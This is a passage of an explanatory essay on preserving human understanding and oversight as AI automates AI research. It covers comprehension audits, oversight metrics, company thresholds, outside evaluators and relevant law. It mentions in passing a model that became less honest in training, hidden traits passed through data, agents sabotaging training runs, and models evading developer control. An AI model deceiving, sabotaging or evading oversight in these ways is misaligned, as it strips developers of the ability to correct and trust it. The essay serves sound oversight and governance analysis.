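A team with a gap in a less critical area gets a conditional pass and a deadline to close the gap. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal. Individual contributors face no discipline, because people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

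### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's work. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail, and suppose the auditors choose at random. The probability that *n* audits all end in a pass is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability *d*, the auditors need

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≥ *d*

which is the same as (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *d*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) ≤ ln(1 − *d*). Since ln(1 − *f*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

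*n* ≥ ln(1 − *d*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

The auditors round the answer up to a whole number. If 10% of contributions would fail and they want a 90% chance of finding at least one, the formula gives −2.3026 ÷ −0.1054 ≈ 21.85, so they need 22 audits. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if 25% would fail and 90 if 5% would.

These numbers hold only if an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If it does so only half the time, audits will find failures in 5% of cases rather than 10%, and auditors will need 45 audits instead of 22 for the same 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

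Random selection is also a slow way to find one bad team. Suppose a company has 20 teams that produce equal amounts, and one of them doesn't understand half of its own work. The company-wide failure rate is then 2.5%, and it takes 91 random audits to have a 90% chance of finding a failure. Four audits of that team would be enough. Warning signs that direct auditors to such a team therefore matter a great deal, though in the fictional case every change had a human reviewer and the problem remained.

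### What a pass would leave out

The audits exempt model internals, so they protect only people's understanding of how a model was designed. The people who trained GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, could in principle have explained every stage of its training and passed an audit without knowing why the model had become less honest. A team could also give a perfect account of a dataset without knowing that it was passing on a hidden trait from another model.

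The exemption is reasonable today because nobody could meet a stricter standard, but its scope could grow. The Lion optimiser is only three lines long, so a team that uses it can explain exactly what it does. The learning rule of Oh and colleagues is itself a neural network, and a team that uses it can explain how researchers found it and how well it performs, but not what it does at each step.

Auditors would have to decide whether such a rule is part of the design or part of a model's internals. If they count it as design, the company can't use it. If they count it as internals, an AI designer could move more and more of its choices into trained networks, leaving less and less that any person had to understand.

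Bodkin and colleagues answer several other objections. Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or can end their access, so the strongest arrangement would be for the law to require audits and not let the company choose its auditor. Staff may prepare answers in advance, so auditors give short notice and ask questions that aren't on their list. A company could hide a project from the auditors, but training an advanced model takes so much computing power that the company's managers would have to keep track of it.

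An engineer could also be blamed for a system that no one could have understood. To avoid this, the proposal holds the team responsible instead of individuals. That is in slight tension with another expected benefit, that staff will pay more attention because they know someone may question them. The prospect of a delayed release may be enough to make a team care, but nobody has tested this.

Some people would let AI do the reviewing and stop requiring human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues reply that companies should keep people involved until someone makes a strong, structured argument that the system is safe without them. The burden of proof should fall on those who want to remove people, because AI checkers often share one another's mistakes. But this requirement would slow down any company that accepted it, which would help rivals that didn't.

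No company has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues outline a trial in which two full-time auditors would carry out 22 audits over about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. The two auditors would grade each team independently and should agree at least 90% of the time. If nearly everyone passed, the trial couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors asked poor questions. To find out, the auditors could also examine some people on work they had no part in, and those people should fail.

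### Measurements and company thresholds

Measuring how automation changes oversight would disrupt a company less than examining its engineers. Besides studies of past defects, Chan and colleagues recommend recording how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what AI agents are allowed to do. Counting an AI system's attempts to subvert its developers takes somewhat more effort. Companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals.

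Chan and colleagues consider these measures most useful in combination. If a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-made work, that would be a greater concern than either trend alone. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it is hard to know what to do with the results. A regulator who learns that researchers now spend 10% of their time on review instead of 20% still has no rule for when to order a stop.

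Many experts doubt that anyone can write such a rule. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 14 ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, researchers in the study were sceptical about defining effective red lines. One worried that making a red line more concrete would make it less relevant to the danger that had prompted it.

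Anthropic has nevertheless set a threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it plans to take as its models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can reach this threshold in two ways. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company sees or expects progress at twice its earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change and further acceleration likely.

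The company's filings for its stock market listing show how hard the second condition is to judge. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

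Outsiders could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from unpublished figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it. In early November, Cotra concluded from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's acceleration that the company had crossed the threshold.

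Basing the decision on expectations has a clear advantage, because a company that waits for benchmark results learns about an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders then need to see the forecasts, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing them.

A threshold based on pace may also come too late to protect understanding. Cotra estimates that for overall progress to double, progress in algorithms has to run about two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power supplies the rest of the gains at its old rate. In a simple model,

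progress in algorithms ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments)

Without extra computing, tripling the left side takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough and very uncertain guess for the present figure is ten. If AI agents supply the extra labour, then by the time the company reaches its threshold, each researcher could be responsible for several times as much work as before. A limit on unreviewed work could take effect much earlier.

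Crossing the line doesn't automatically stop research. Zinner describes Anthropic's plans to record critical development activity, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by people and AI systems, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish risk reports for outside review. These measures could catch an agent that sabotages a training run, but none requires an engineer to show that they understand the run. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work.

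Anthropic attaches some importance to human understanding. In its November 2 filing, the company said it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive models on its own without meaningful human supervision or understanding, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*. It was also considering policy changes to keep people in control. The wording doesn't make clear whether supervision without understanding would be enough.

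### Evaluators inside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. These evaluators can examine systems that the public never sees and check whether a company's evidence supports its claims. Outsiders can find weak arguments even with less access. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was based on Anthropic's February 2026 report and some unpublished material that the company shared. METR found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

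The value of such reviews depends on their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments did not change the reviewers' conclusions, but if it had vetoed the review, readers might never have heard of it. For its November assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, METR had the right to disclose any redactions, so readers at least knew that evidence was missing.

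Neither company's promise includes testing what its staff understand, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the access would make comprehension audits possible. Evaluators who have spent months learning a company's systems have already done the slowest part of preparing for such an audit.

### Slowing research down, or keeping people in it

Building AI systems more slowly would also give people more time to understand each one. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed checkpoints based on what models can do. In August 2026 Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggested limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. They also suggested a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

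A delay would directly slow the loop in which each system helps build the next. If building a model takes three months and each model can start work on its successor immediately, three years is enough for 12 generations. If each model has to wait six months first, a generation takes nine months, and three years is enough for only four. People could use the extra six months to study the new model, but the rule wouldn't require them to. Bodkin and colleagues found no pacing proposal that makes progress depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building.

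Companies are reluctant to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but makes the rest of its pacing plan depend on the whole industry. In that reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

A month later, on November 30, the company did act alone on releases. Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was costly for a company that sells access to its models. But pausing general release does not by itself prevent a company from using new models internally, where they could help design their successors.

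In December 2025, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argued in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI to do research with people instead of improving itself. AI systems would learn to work with researchers at every stage, from choosing ideas to running experiments, so that the researchers became more capable too. Weston and Foerster expected this to be faster and safer than pursuing full self-improvement.

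Co-improvement is attractive because researchers would gain understanding from the work itself. Someone who helped choose an experiment and argued with an AI system about the results would need less persuading to study them afterwards. But collaboration can become shallow. Claude already collaborates on or leads more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development, and some of the company's staff say they lose track of what they are doing. A company that adopted co-improvement would still need to check that its researchers were learning, and could do so with an oral examination.

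### What the law requires

Other industries already have legal tests of knowledge. In the United States, for example, people must pass examinations to get the licence required to operate a nuclear reactor. Bodkin and colleagues caution that such rules concern machines whose principles engineers understand well. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certifiers check whether a company has suitable management processes, not what its staff know.

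The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that people understand AI. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limitations, notice faults, guard against relying on them too readily, and override or stop them. Bodkin and colleagues object that the article doesn't clearly specify how much the overseers must understand.

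Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for systems with listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Designing other AI systems is not one of the listed uses. The Act also exempts research and development on a system before the developer puts it on the market or into service, so Article 14 will generally not apply to an agent that designs models inside an AI company.

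California's law does cover such agents. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of these assessments. The law names a model evading its developer's control as one of the risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also passed an AI safety law. Bodkin and colleagues cite both laws as part of a trend towards more formal procedures at AI companies.

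International commitments have been narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That principle does not prevent a company from letting AI design every part of its next model.

| Rule or proposal | Standing | Reaches systems used only inside a company | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Not binding | Yes | Approve and assist |
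| Comprehension audits | Untried proposal | Yes | Explain the design without AI help |
| Anthropic's threshold | Company policy | Yes | Monitor, test and report |
| Delay before AI research use | Proposal | Yes | Wait |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, postponed | Generally no | Design systems that overseers can understand |
| California's 2025 act | Law in force | Yes | Assess risks and report them |

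California could add the audits' test to its own law, which already requires developers to send the state summaries about internal use. Legislators could require each summary to include how many contributions an independent auditor examined, how the auditor chose them, and how many of the teams failed.
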